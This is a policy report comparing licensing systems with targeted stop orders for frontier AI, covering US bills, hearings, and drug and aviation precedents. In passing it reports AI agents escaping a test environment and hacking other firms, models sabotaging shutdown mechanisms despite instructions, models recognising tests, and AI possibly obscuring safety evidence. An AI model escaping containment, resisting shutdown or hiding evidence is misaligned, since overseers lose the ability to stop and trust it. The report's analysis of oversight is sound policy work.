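# Licensing Systems and Targeted Stop Powers for Frontier AI

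## What stopping frontier AI development means, and two ways to empower a government to do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies build such models, and since the summer of 2026 the heads of several of them have said publicly that development may have to slow down. A government that wants the power to stop a developer has two main instruments. Under a licensing system, which needs a statute, a developer may not train, use or release a covered model until an agency has approved it. Under a targeted stop power, developers need no prior approval, but an executive agency may issue a stop order halting a named model, training run or developer when a stated danger appears.

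Medicines are a familiar example of licensing. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial evidence and approved the drug. If the FDA does nothing, the drug stays off the market.

The nearest everyday example of a stop order is the grounding of an aircraft. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months and killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order that barred the type from flying. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, cites that order as one of the precedents for AI. The FAA had also certified the 737 MAX, which is a kind of licensing, so it had both instruments. But it missed the fault during certification and issued the stop order only after the deaths.

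### Four stages at which a government could step in

"Stopping AI" can mean stopping a training run, stopping a company from using a model internally, stopping a release, or switching off a model that the public already uses. A government has to control something different in each case.

In a training run, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, using thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Nobody can test the finished model yet, so officials have little to go on except the scale of the run, and rules therefore usually target computing power. A rule can set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) above which a run needs permission or is prohibited. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an international regime in which states prohibit runs above the threshold, monitor chips to verify compliance and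 restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on spreading one run across many sites. The paper argues for acting before a catastrophically dangerous model exists, because afterwards someone would have to monitor the chips that run it as well as those that train new models, which may be prohibitively difficult.

Developers can also stop a run themselves, without a government order. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that OpenAI had to pause its model training after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

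Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A limit on training comes too early to control this use, and a rule about release may never apply. The main obstacle is regulators' lack of information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that they cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Internal systems may also change faster than released ones, without dated versions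 that a regulator could approve. Controlling internal deployment therefore requires access to the company, through reporting duties, whistleblowers or inspectors on the premises. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July were in an internal test at the time, so a licence that covered only public release would not have prevented the incident.

Public release is easier to control, because it happens on a particular day and the developer wants people to know about it. An agency can require approval beforehand, much as the FDA does. Many companies release a model by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers send requests through an interface (an API), while others publish the weights for anyone to download. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training, weight release and API access as separate steps that could each require their own approval.

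What a government can do after a model is released depends largely on how it was released. If the model runs on its developer's servers, an order to the developer can end its operation everywhere. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from all users. If the weights are public, copies are on machines that the developer does not control, so the order would have to reach the cloud companies and other owners of the chips. AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, are even harder to stop. Perez points out that an agent's activity can spread across several companies' systems, so stopping it on one leaves it running on another, and that a capable agent may try to defeat the stop.

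A government can have the legal authority to stop an AI system but lack the technical means, or the reverse. Perez looked for both in 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded each case. In roughly 80 per cent of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and similar harms mostly lacked a clear legal authority to intervene, while those involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents mostly lacked a working way to halt the system. This split is suggestive at best, because the coding depends on judgements about what might have happened and the incidents are not a sample of frontier training runs. It still gives reason to doubt that a new legal power would be enough for the most autonomous systems.

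### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

In the United States the legal authority for a stop can come in three forms, and they differ a great deal in strength.

A statute is a law that Congress enacts with the president's signature or over the president's veto. In general, only a statute can make it illegal for a private company to train a model without permission, or empower an agency to punish a company that does.

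An agency rule fills in the details of a statute. Congress might require a licence for "covered models" and let an agency decide which models those are, which tests they must pass and what evidence the developer must submit. The agency normally publishes a draft, invites public comments and responds to them before issuing the final rule, a procedure known as rulemaking. The rule binds companies much as a statute does, but the agency may not go beyond what Congress authorised.

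An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can take effect immediately, but a later president can revoke it. The president can use one to direct how agencies use the powers they already have, but not to give them powers that Congress never granted.

Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 reflects both the limits of executive orders and a political choice. It deals with the risks of frontier models, but under one of its clauses, nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing for developing new models. As of early October 2026, Perez found no federal regime for stopping AI. The state AI laws Perez found impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to halt a system in operation. A licensing system would therefore need a new statute and almost certainly a set of rules under it. A stop order can sometimes rely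 on an older law, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic in June.

### From the Senate hearing of 2023 to the calls for pacing in 2026

Both instruments came up at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman's first choice was a dedicated regulator that would require a licence for any project above a set level of capability and could revoke licences it had granted. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for an FDA-style safety review before wide release and, separately, for a nimble agency with "authority to call things back".

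Senator Lindsey Graham liked the comparison with nuclear power plants, which nobody in the United States may build without a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Altman told another senator that the scheme was meant for the much more powerful systems he expected to follow, not for the models of 2023.

Critics soon asked who would benefit from licensing. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a commentary from mid-2023, noted that the federal government already licenses broadcasters, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and warned that a licence tends to protect its holder from competition. The commentary also recounted that, nine days after the hearing, Altman said OpenAI would cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. His statement shows that it is easier to endorse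 regulation in general than to accept specific conditions, though it does not show that his request to the Senate was insincere.

Later in 2023, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, listed licences and emergency shutdown powers as separate ways for the government to slow or stop AI development, alongside export controls and the tracking of domestic chips. In an emergency, the regulator would send a cease-and-desist order to the developer concerned. In a graver case, it could start a moratorium, which the president and eventually Congress could then confirm. Larsen tied these emergency powers to chip tracking, reasoning that nobody could build an advanced system in total secrecy if the regulator knew who owned the largest computing clusters. To help the government monitor AI development, he also proposed a body to track it, ways of tracing outputs back to a model,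 and protection for whistleblowers.

He did not call for an immediate pause, because he expected companies to stockpile chips during a short one and advance rapidly when it ended. The main objection to his scheme was that its value depended almost entirely on whether the regulator could tell dangerous runs from safe ones. An agency that could not would do damage with such broad discretion.

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. They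 argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone together. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate halt.

"Pacing" has no settled meaning yet. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. The think tank IFP finds the term vague and proposes an if-then version. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and if a developer crossed that threshold, policy would steer its staff and chips towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. Licences and stop orders are distinct from pacing, but either instrument could enforce either version.

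Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the July statement and published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could have caused catastrophic damage. He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

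Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the appeal within nine hours. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which established firms bend rules to their own advantage. He and others also objected that China would catch up. Amodei partly agreed, saying that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

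*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the companies need not wait for a law, and lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Senator Schiff replied in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that unenforceable voluntary commitments "will not cut it". Bills of both kinds reached Congress that autumn. The chief executives had agreed on a direction, but Perez observes that proposals about the pace of development do not settle the legal conditions for stopping a system that is already running.

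### Permission beforehand or intervention afterwards

The two instruments differ most in what happens when an agency does nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait, and must show that its model is safe enough, whereas under a stop power it can carry on unless officials show that there is a danger. This is a strong argument for licences when the harm would be irreversible, because they do not depend on anyone noticing the danger in time.

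A licensing system requires Congress to pass a statute and an agency to write rules and hire people who can judge a frontier model. Every covered developer then has to wait for approval, including those whose models are harmless. A stop order can be issued quickly and without affecting other developers. But someone has to notice the danger in time and get the evidence to an official with authority, and that official has to be willing to act against a valuable company, perhaps while experts still disagree.

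In practice the two approaches overlap. The agency that Altman and Graham described in 2023 could revoke a licence, which amounts to a stop order against a licence holder. To issue stop orders in time, an agency needs regular information from developers who have done nothing wrong, so it ends up with some features of a licensing system.

The choice between a licensing system and a targeted stop power depends on speed, stale rules, capacity, legality and misuse. Speed is the time from the first warning to a halt. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Any trigger, meaning the condition that brings a model under a rule or permits a stop order, can go stale. Larsen warned in 2023 that a fixed definition of a dangerous model could quickly go out of date. Capacity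 means the staff, information and technical skill an agency needs to judge a model, or even to know that it exists. Legality depends on whether Congress has granted the power and whether the courts would let the agency use it. Misuse can mean an official punishing a disfavoured company, or a company shaping the licence to keep rivals out. IFP, which favours preparing to pace AI research, says near-term measures must not set up a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

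## How a licensing system for frontier AI would work

A licensing law needs both mandatory testing and a regulator with the power to veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination approval regulation. A firm must test its product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Officials would have little basis for a refusal without required tests, and the developer would still make the decision if the agency had no veto.

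Several proposals resemble licensing but have only one of its parts. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, or pay at least $1 million a day. Release would depend on taking part in the tests, so a model that did badly could apparently still go on sale.

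### From application to revocation

A licensing system first has to define which AI it covers. The statute can set the trigger itself, usually as a compute threshold, or leave it to the agency. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence define "advanced" AI and let them revise the definition as the technology changes. This keeps the definition current, but a developer planning a large training run might not know whether it will need a permit by the time the run starts.

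The law also has to define what counts as one model. Unlike a drug, which is a particular molecule, an AI model can change while keeping the same name. A developer can retrain it on a little extra data (fine-tuning) or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous.

The developer then applies for a license, much as a drug company sends the FDA a large file of trial results and manufacturing data. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) would require developers to prove that they protect the weights from theft, have tested the model at regular intervals during training, and will monitor it after release. The testing includes red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do harm.

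The agency needs to know about these tests before the developer runs them. A drug company has trouble hiding a failed trial because it must register the drug with the FDA before studying it in people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part. An AI company can run a test in private as often as it likes and submit only the best result. So a licensing system would probably have to start with registration, well before the developer asks for approval.

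Someone then has to run the tests, or at least check them. Developers know their models best but have the most to gain from a pass. Government evaluators have no such stake, but there are few of them. Several American bills would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to examine models. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed on one of these bills, explains the preference for private verifiers over CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, by saying that the necessary tests do not exist yet. That is a decent reason to have many groups working on tests, but it is also a problem for any licensing system, which needs some test from its first day.

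Private verifiers raise the same problem as financial auditors, who depend on the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, relies on such verifiers. It would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether they remain independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

The standard of proof is the hardest part to write, and it could take at least two different forms. The agency could require the model to pass a fixed list of tests, such as one that checks whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. Such a rule is predictable, but it misses any danger that is not on the list. Or the agency could ask the developer for a full argument that the model is safe, which can cover unfamiliar dangers but leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. Smith's version is close to the second, since the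 developer would have to demonstrate that the model behaves safely and fix any problems found in testing. Carpenter and Ezell warn against setting the standard too high. Anyone can imagine a sufficiently capable model causing a catastrophe, so an agency that refused every model with a conceivable path to disaster would never approve one.

What happens when the agency misses a deadline matters more than the deadline itself. A new medicine can't be sold until the regulator approves it, even if the decision is late. Under American merger law, large companies must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but the merger may go ahead if officials take no action. A frontier AI statute could use either default. The merger rule would protect developers from a slow agency, but it would give up much of the advantage of licensing, because a dangerous model would be released whenever officials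 were too busy to object.

Approval usually comes with conditions. An agency might allow a model to run on the developer's own servers but forbid publication of the weights, or require the developer to watch for attempts at misuse and report incidents. The agency needs to check that developers meet these conditions, because a company has much less incentive to satisfy the regulator once it has approval. The record in medicine is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the further research that companies had promised the FDA on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

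A licensing system must also define which changes to an approved model need a new licence. If every update needed one, developers would delay even security fixes, but if none did, a company could license a weak version and then improve it. One compromise is to require a new review when a change raises the model's measured capabilities by a set amount or removes a safeguard, and only a notice for everything else. The developer would then have to measure the effect of each change, and the agency would have to trust the measurement or repeat it.

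Suspension and revocation are the last steps in the licensing procedure. They are easier for the agency than issuing a stop order to an unlicensed developer, because the agency already has a file on the model, a contact at the company and a list of conditions the company accepted.

A fine of $1 million a day might not deter a company earning billions from its newest model, since it comes to $365 million a year. The Sanders bill would impose much harsher penalties, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders and ten-year bans on individual employees working in the industry.

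### Licences to develop and licences to release

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors in July 2023, set out the early academic case for licensing. It suggested that governments could require a licence either to develop a frontier model or to deploy one widely, but that licences were suitable only for the highest-risk activities. Most later proposals require a licence at one or both of these stages.

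Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, describes the combined version in the most detail, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre. OpenAI would need a development licence to train a frontier model there, then a third licence to offer the model to customers. Smith also describes two simpler designs. One would use a single licence for the whole process. The other would require a licence only for release, but the decision would depend on how the developer had trained the model and how well it had protected it. This last design would take the fewest agency resources. The developer would know during training that the agency could refuse the licence, but officials would find out about bad security only after the training run had finished.

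He argues against regulating release alone because that would not prevent theft. If a cluster of chips has weak security, a foreign state can steal the model as soon as training ends, before the developer applies for a release licence.

A different weakness of development licences is that the agency has no finished model to test. Its decision therefore depends mostly on its judgement of the developer, and not of the model as it would for a release licence. The agency can inspect the building, the security and the training plan, and it can require pauses in training for the developer to test the partly trained model before continuing.

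A drug company needs the FDA's clearance before it tries an experimental drug on people, as well as the better-known approval to sell the drug. People who ask for "an FDA for AI" and mean only a check before release are leaving out the earlier step.

The Sanders bill is the clearest American proposal for a licence to develop. Companies would need a permit to work on advanced AI at all, and to get one they would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. That access would directly address the problem of information. The bill would also require far more than other bills do, and in November 2026 Wilkins was unsure whether moderate Democrats would support it.

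### The MONITOR Act and China's filing rule

On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, the centrepiece of what his office called a "major AI safety package" (press release, Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act as a full licensing regime for advanced models, under which a developer needs approval before releasing one. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. States could keep stricter laws of their own. In September, Schiff had already called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

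Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. If so, it would mainly change developers' rights. A company waiting for informal consent has no published standard to meet and no clear decision to challenge in court, and a statute could provide both. Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce his.

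Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use verifiers, but the government would have to act to stop a release. For the July version, her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists an annual independent audit, a public register of developers and a published report on the capabilities and risks of each new model. The *Washington Examiner* op-ed adds that verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, and the developer could release the model unless the court agreed. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval, even if the verifier's report were the same. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety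 standards, although all three would let the government block dangerous models.

China already reviews some generative AI services before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators test the service themselves and can withhold the filing number, so in practice the company has to wait for their consent. By the end of March 2025, the agency had listed 346 services.

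A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so an examiner can read an answer and decide whether it breaks the rule. It is much harder to tell from a list of answers whether a model would help to design a weapon or try to escape from its developer. The Chinese system therefore shows that a government can screen hundreds of AI services, but it provides little evidence about whether screening would catch the dangers that worry American legislators. China's rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

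### Why approval works for medicines

Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA, and he and Ezell are cautious about copying it. They argue that drug approval depends on conditions that regulators and doctors took decades to build.

One condition is that experts mostly know what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and there are standard measurements of liver damage and good statistics on how often it leads to a transplant or death. Trials also include enough patients to reveal dangerous side effects. Another condition is that new medicines are hard to make and sell in secret, because insurers pay only for recognised products and licensed doctors have to prescribe them. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. They earn most from their newest products, so they will soon apply again.

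That last condition probably holds for AI as well, perhaps more strongly, because a frontier model loses its commercial lead within months and its developer would return to the agency several times a year.

Carpenter and Ezell think drug-style approval fits AI worst where it depends on knowledge of harms. There is no large sample of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability, and there may be possible harms that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming helps only with dangers that somebody has anticipated. They compare it with the stress tests that American financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis without including a severe enough fall in house prices. Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do, so a model may behave better in a test than in use.

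AI companies also receive little oversight. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each large bank every quarter. AI developers faced nothing similar when the paper came out. Carpenter and Ezell's other main concern is enforcement against developers who do not apply at all. The size of training runs makes this enforcement easier, because a company that needs a huge data centre is hard to miss. But it would become harder if training methods got cheaper or a developer worked in a country with looser rules.

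AI models also differ from drugs in the risk they pose without being released, which bears directly on the stage at which a license should be required. A failed drug goes unused and hardly anyone would steal it, but an AI model that its developer has decided not to release can still be stolen, and the developer can still use it.

Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for licensing frontier AI may not exist yet but could develop, as they did for medicines. A 1906 US law gave the federal government something like a stop power over drugs. It could inspect them and remove them from the market, but it could not veto new ones. Licensing, in the form of review before sale, came in the 1930s after a crisis, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Regulators could similarly learn what to test for in AI by starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports.

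Drug regulators also learned to use stand-ins for the outcomes they care about. In some areas of medicine, the FDA approves most new drugs on the basis of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, before it knows whether patients live longer. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another server is a similar stand-in for the harm that officials fear. But doctors can later check whether patients with shrinking tumours lived longer. The equivalent check for AI would mean waiting to see whether models that can copy themselves cause a catastrophe, which no one would want to do.

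Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a limit to the historical argument. Drug regulation took most of a century to mature, and the worst risks from AI might do irreversible damage while regulators were still learning. If one takes those risks seriously, the lesson of 1906 could be to start with light rules because they are feasible, or to start with a crude veto because regulators must not wait for the crisis. Carpenter and Ezell lean towards starting with light rules but do not rule out starting with a veto.

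### Would a licence protect the companies that hold it?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He draws on his time at the FCC, where he oversaw more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters originally received theirs on the understanding that they would serve the public with diverse and fair programmes. Over the years, the industry got these duties weakened or removed but kept its exclusive rights. Wheeler expects the same to happen with AI, and says a licence would be a "golden ticket" for the largest companies.

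He also thinks the scheme is impractical. As FCC chairman he helped to shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Anyone can download an open AI model, change it and run it, so he expects "pirate AI" to operate outside any licensing system.

The two halves of Wheeler's argument are in some tension. Radio licences create monopolies because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place. As Wheeler says, AI models are not scarce in that way, and an agency could approve ten of them as easily as one. Medicine is again the better comparison for competition, since the approval process makes it expensive to bring a rival drug to market but does not keep it out. The pirate radio comparison is even weaker for frontier models, because a laptop can adapt a small model but is nowhere near powerful enough to train a frontier one. Wheeler's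 point does show that refusing a licence has only a temporary effect, because it achieves little once another company anywhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

Supporters of regulation reply that the rules need to reach only a few large companies. Representative Jay Obernolte's office made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, an audit bill he introduced with Trahan, saying that it concentrates oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models. A licensing bill could cover different companies, but one with similar coverage would exempt almost every AI start-up.

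This answers the worry that a student or a small firm would need a federal permit, but it does much less for competition among the leading developers. A newcomer would need a licence just as it became a serious rival to the established companies, and it would have less money and less experience with the agency than they did. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval systems work only in a fairly concentrated industry. An agency can watch a few developers but probably not hundreds. Wheeler's otherwise impractical system would therefore become practical under the concentration he wants to prevent.

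Wheeler would keep the new agency and enforceable standards from Altman's 2023 proposal but drop the licence. His standards would apply to everyone who offers AI and would be based on its effects, much as a building code sets how well a house must resist an earthquake. This seems a better way to address fraud or discrimination than a licence that covers only the largest companies. But if a model could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it, enforcing a standard afterwards is too late.

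### Models that stay inside the company

In the spring of 2026 the White House was considering an executive order that might have required government approval before AI models were released. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that models would be released after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Some of the reactions collected in a newsletter article, which the advocacy group Encode reposted, were about free speech. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expected approval to give people a false sense of security, since a laboratory test can cover only a few of the ways people will use a general-purpose model.

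Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a different objection, probably the most serious one to the kind of licence in the MONITOR Act. She said that many of the worst risks come from what companies do with their models internally. A barrier to release does nothing about those risks, and it lengthens the time a company has an advanced model that nobody outside can examine.

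Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and would have released it in March, but the agency's review takes until July. The model stays inside the company for four more months. Throughout, its staff can use it to write code and help build the next model, while independent researchers have only the old one. If release requirements were strict, a company might even decide never to apply. It could keep its best model internal and sell what the model produces, such as software, designs or a smaller model trained with its help.

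The size of the effect would depend on when the review happens. If verifiers work inside the company during training, they will have finished much of the review by the time the model is ready. Outsiders would also know about the model, which partly answers Toner's complaint about secrecy. But the verifiers' knowledge would not give independent researchers access to the model, or help the people who defend power grids and banks against hackers prepare for what it can do.

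Toner preferred to give government experts early access to models without a veto over their release. In her example, the federal cybersecurity agency could have used early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials, to coordinate the defence of critical infrastructure. This approach would be quick and need little new law, but the company could still release a model whatever the experts thought of it.

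Others have concluded that models should be reviewed before companies use them internally. In September 2026, at least 18 advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was milder and would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December, would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment.

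A licence for internal use would change the developer's incentives. Under a release licence, a company loses sales during a slow review but can still use the model for its own research. If it also had to wait to use the model internally, it would lose that research use as well, and would gain nothing by keeping a finished model secret. Companies would therefore fight such a licence harder and press the agency harder for a quick decision.

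It would be difficult to say when internal use begins, because engineers run a model constantly during development. Internal versions change so often that requiring a permit for each one would either stop work or lead to permits being approved without real review. It seems more workable to license the laboratory, as governments license a nuclear plant to operate, and to attach conditions to certain uses. For instance, a developer might need separate permission before letting a model run AI research with little human supervision or giving it access to the company's own security systems. Inspectors would then check logs and access rights without having to assess every version.

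Even this would leave a gap, because a model has to be tested before anyone can decide whether to license its use, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Only rules on the test environment could have applied at that point, and such rules belong in a licence to develop.

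## How a targeted stop order would work

Unlike a licensing agency, an agency with only a stop power usually acts on a model that is already running. Its order has to state the danger, what must stop and what would allow a restart.

Perez analyses any such stop along four dimensions. Technical affordances are the physically possible interruptions and the damage each might do. Interruption authority is the power to order an interruption and the procedure for objecting to it. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence.

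An escalator is simple to stop because it has a button that anyone may press, and anyone can see that a rider has fallen. People still fail to act. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. A chemical plant is harder to stop because a sudden shutdown can cause the accident that operators want to prevent. On a railway, stopping one train puts the next one at risk, so drivers, signallers and controllers have to coordinate. Perez argues that AI agents can present all of these difficulties at once.

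### Trigger, evidence and authority

The trigger can be a harm that has already happened or a risk of one. Harm is easier to prove, but an order issued only after harm occurs comes too late for the first victims. Regulators can act earlier on a risk, though there is more room to dispute it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, uses both triggers. After a serious incident, the competent agency may require a developer to suspend or recall a system. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can also act during a transition period if it finds a risk of serious harm.

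The evidence for a stop order would mostly come from the developer. Perez describes many triggers as self-judging, because the company that would have to stop also decides whether the trigger has been met. California and New York define reportable incidents quite precisely, and these can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But neither state's law specifies what the office that receives the report should do with it.

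AI systems, unlike aircraft and chemical plants, could also distort the evidence used to judge their safety. Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that, once AI automates research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be good at obscuring evidence. Perez therefore wants outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models and tests. He would also require companies that use a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time, whereas EU law requires them to inform the provider first. Some older safety rules also draw on workers' knowledge. In a California oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the operator in charge of the unit may order one.

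Laws differ in how much an official can do without a court. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal judge for an order. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own emergency order under the Clean Air Act if a lawsuit is impracticable. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown of an AI system to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies, with no dedicated institution behind it, would work in an emergency.

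Giving the power to one named official makes it clearer who has to prepare, but the official may still not act. Airline pilots, for example, are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

### What exactly the order halts

An order to withdraw a chatbot from the developer's own servers is fairly simple. Stopping an agent is more complicated because an agent has two parts, which often run on different companies' servers. The model only produces text requesting an action, and an ordinary program carries it out using passwords and accounts that someone has given it.

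Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Each has a weakness. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need. None of these interventions cancels a payment the agent has already made or recalls a message it has sent. Perez found no law that provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once.

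An agent may resist being stopped. In experiments from 2025 that Perez cites, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The rate was only about 16 per cent in another group's test with realistic and harmless situations, so the higher figure is probably a poor guide to everyday use. It is still a good reason to build the stop outside the model, for example by revoking the agent's passwords. An agent can also be too easy to stop. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The system therefore has to verify who sent a stop command.

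The order should also address the condition the system is left in. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. This cut the air supply to the brakes, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. If an AI agent were managing the electricity for a country's desalination plants, simply switching it off could leave people without water. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.

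### Compliance, appeal and restart

Anyone can check whether a company has withdrawn a public chatbot by trying to use it. Checking that the company has deleted a model or stopped using it internally is much harder. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models trained on pictures it had collected without proper consent. The FTC relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. An AI developer could copy the weights before deleting them, so an agency would need inspectors or reliable logs.

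A company can also obey an order in a way that defeats its purpose. A US court told Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the court held it in contempt.

The main choice about appeals is whether an appeal suspends the order. If it does, a developer can keep a dangerous model running by going to court. If it does not, the developer bears the cost of a mistaken order until the review ends. A quick review limits that cost, but judges would have only days to master the technical evidence.

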